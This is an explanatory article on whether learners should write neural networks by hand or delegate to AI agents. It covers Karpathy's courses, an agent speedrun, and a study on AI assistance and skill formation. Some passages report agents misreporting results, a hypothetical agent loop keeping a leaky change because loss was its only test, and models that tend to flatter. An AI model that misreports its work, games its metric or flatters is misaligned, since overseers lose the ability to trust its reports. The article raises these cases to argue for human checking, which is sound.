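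Working with agents also takes practice. In 2026, the topics ARENA participants most often asked for included agentic coding workflows, red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. These participants had just written a transformer themselves and, on average, felt very confident about it, so another week of writing networks by hand would probably have been less useful to them than a week of supervising agents. Agents can also check code, sometimes better than people, as the ignored setting in the speedrun shows.

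The case for writing a GPT yourself is that somebody still has to decide what to ask the AI for and notice when its answer is wrong. Suppose a learner sets up a loop like autoresearch on the Shakespeare model. The agent rewrites the attention code to make it faster and accidentally shifts the causal mask by one place. The model can now attend to the character it should predict, so the validation loss falls sharply. The loop keeps the change because the loss is its only test, and every later experiment builds on it. A person who has written a causal mask will be suspicious of such a large improvement and know how to test for a leak.

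Prime Intellect's agents made mistakes that were less dramatic and that a student of the makemore lectures could recognise. They sometimes tried a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have rejected good ideas. Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Both agents kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove parts one at a time and retune the rest, the record improved by about 20 steps.

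Agents' summaries of the work also need checking. The company's monitoring agent gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had a run at 2,949, an error that only someone who had looked at the data could catch. Claude said that Codex had never repeated its runs with different random seeds in one phase of the experiment. When challenged, it admitted that it had overlooked the repeat runs because of how Codex named its files.

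Karpathy's own use of AI for coding has changed. He told Patel in October 2025 that he had written nanochat mostly by hand, with autocomplete, because agents were not much help. They kept trying to bring in PyTorch's standard tool for coordinating several GPUs, although he had deliberately written his own. He was more willing to use AI for the tokenizer because, although he knows Rust less well, he could compare the Rust code with a Python version he fully understood. In January 2026 he wrote on X that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to leaving about 80% to agents. He had also begun to notice that his ability to write code by hand was weakening.

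So agents' trouble with nanochat is no longer a good argument for coding by hand. But Karpathy already knew how to do the work he delegated, and a beginner who starts by delegating lacks the knowledge to check the code. Writing one engine and one transformer by hand is therefore still worthwhile. For a future research engineer, Song's four lectures plus lecture 4, on diagnosing bad training, would take about 47 hours at Song's rate. The rest of the 90 hours would be better spent on an evaluation or a small training project with an agent. This recommendation assumes that people learn to check code partly by writing it, and a recent experiment tested a similar idea.

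### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The other half worked without AI.

Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two exercises, with instructions to work as fast as they could. In one, they wrote a timer that prints every second while other functions run. In the other, they retrieved records and handled errors from missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without AI, that covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because they did not want small syntax errors to affect the scores.

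The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research. (The paper also gives a gap of 17%, but its figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%.) The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the AI group. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which is worrying for anyone whose job will be to check an agent's code. People without AI had met more errors during the exercises and fixed them alone, which probably gave them practice at debugging.

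The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI had saved significantly more time, partly because the people without it struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints on that syntax in the main trial, and the time saving mostly disappeared, while the difference in learning remained.

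They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
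| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and took 23 minutes. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged 33% and took 24 minutes. So the people who tried to understand the code took no longer on average, although the four who had the assistant write everything finished a few minutes sooner.

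These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The 86% also comes from a group of only two people, which is almost no evidence by itself, so it is not a reason to generate code first and ask questions later.

The trial is also small and short. Participants took the quiz straight after the exercises, so the trial can't show whether the gap would have lasted a month. They had a chat window, whereas today's agents edit files and run programs themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss of knowledge, since users spend less time thinking about what to ask. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as many readers took it to. The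 paper doesn't prove that AI makes people slower, since the AI group was slightly faster. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

Later experiments on related questions, which were not replications of this one, have given mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later test scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved people's work at the time but lowered their later unaided performance by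 about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

The average effect of AI on learning therefore seems to depend on the subject, the assistant and the people. The difference in learning between people who asked for explanations and people who asked for answers is more consistent. People chose their own approach in each case, so part of that difference may come from the people rather than the approach. Still, it fits the older evidence that attempting a problem helps, and asking for an explanation takes little extra time or effort.

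### When to switch the assistant off

A beginner on Karpathy's course can decide separately for each task, depending on whether the task is what the lecture is meant to teach.

| Task | Assistant |
|---|---|
| Installing PyTorch, fixing Python syntax, drawing plots | On |
| Writing the new part, such as a backward rule or the causal mask | Off for the first attempt |
| After ten minutes stuck | On for a hint or a question about the concept, without code |
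| After the code passes its tests | On, to criticise it or plant a bug |
| Rebuilding from memory a week later | Off |
| Repeating something the learner can already write | On |

Using the assistant for syntax is reasonable, because people in the pilot who struggled with syntax learned nothing about Trio while they did. But somebody who is weak in Python needs to learn the syntax too, and should switch the assistant off for it, particularly before a coding test. Autocomplete should also be off during the first attempt, or it will suggest the whole mask after a few characters.

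The riskiest moment is when the code fails. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the four people who pasted errors into a chat and tried whatever came back had the lowest scores and the longest times. It is better to write down a guess about the cause first, then ask the assistant whether the guess makes sense. Some assistants have a learning mode meant to encourage this, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, though the study did not test one.

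Nanda suggests that learners describe a technique in their own words, then give a language model the relevant paper and ask it to criticize the description. Models tend to flatter, so he suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the description. This also works for code.

After finishing the GPT, the learner can leave the assistant on and practise supervising it. The following function is useful to have before an agent changes anything. As before, it assumes the model returns only its scores.

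```python
import math, torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

@torch.no_grad()
def check(model, tokens, vocab_size):
    model.eval()                                   # switches dropout off
    before = model(tokens)
    changed = tokens.clone()
    changed[:, -1] = (changed[:, -1] + 1) % vocab_size
    after = model(changed)
    # earlier scores must not depend on the last token
    assert torch.allclose(before[:, :-1], after[:, :-1], atol=1e-5)
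    loss = F.cross_entropy(before[:, :-1].flatten(0, 1),
                           tokens[:, 1:].flatten())
    print(loss.item(), math.log(vocab_size))       # close before training
```

In a loop like autoresearch, the program could run the leak test after every change and reject any version that fails, no matter how low its loss is.

A good first task for an agent is to give the Shakespeare model a KV cache, the list of past keys and values that microgpt keeps. Before asking, the learner writes down that the number of parameters shouldn't change and that the scores with and without the cache should agree except for rounding.

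The agent's version may well pass this test on 100 characters and fail on 300. Karpathy's program gives the model only the latest 256 characters and numbers their positions from the start each time. Once the text exceeds that length, every character moves to a new position at each step, but the cached keys and values still contain its old position. A learner who has written the position vectors can work this out and choose a test that is long enough. They can then decide whether to clear the cache at that point, which is simple but slower, or have the agent change how the model represents positions, which requires retraining it.
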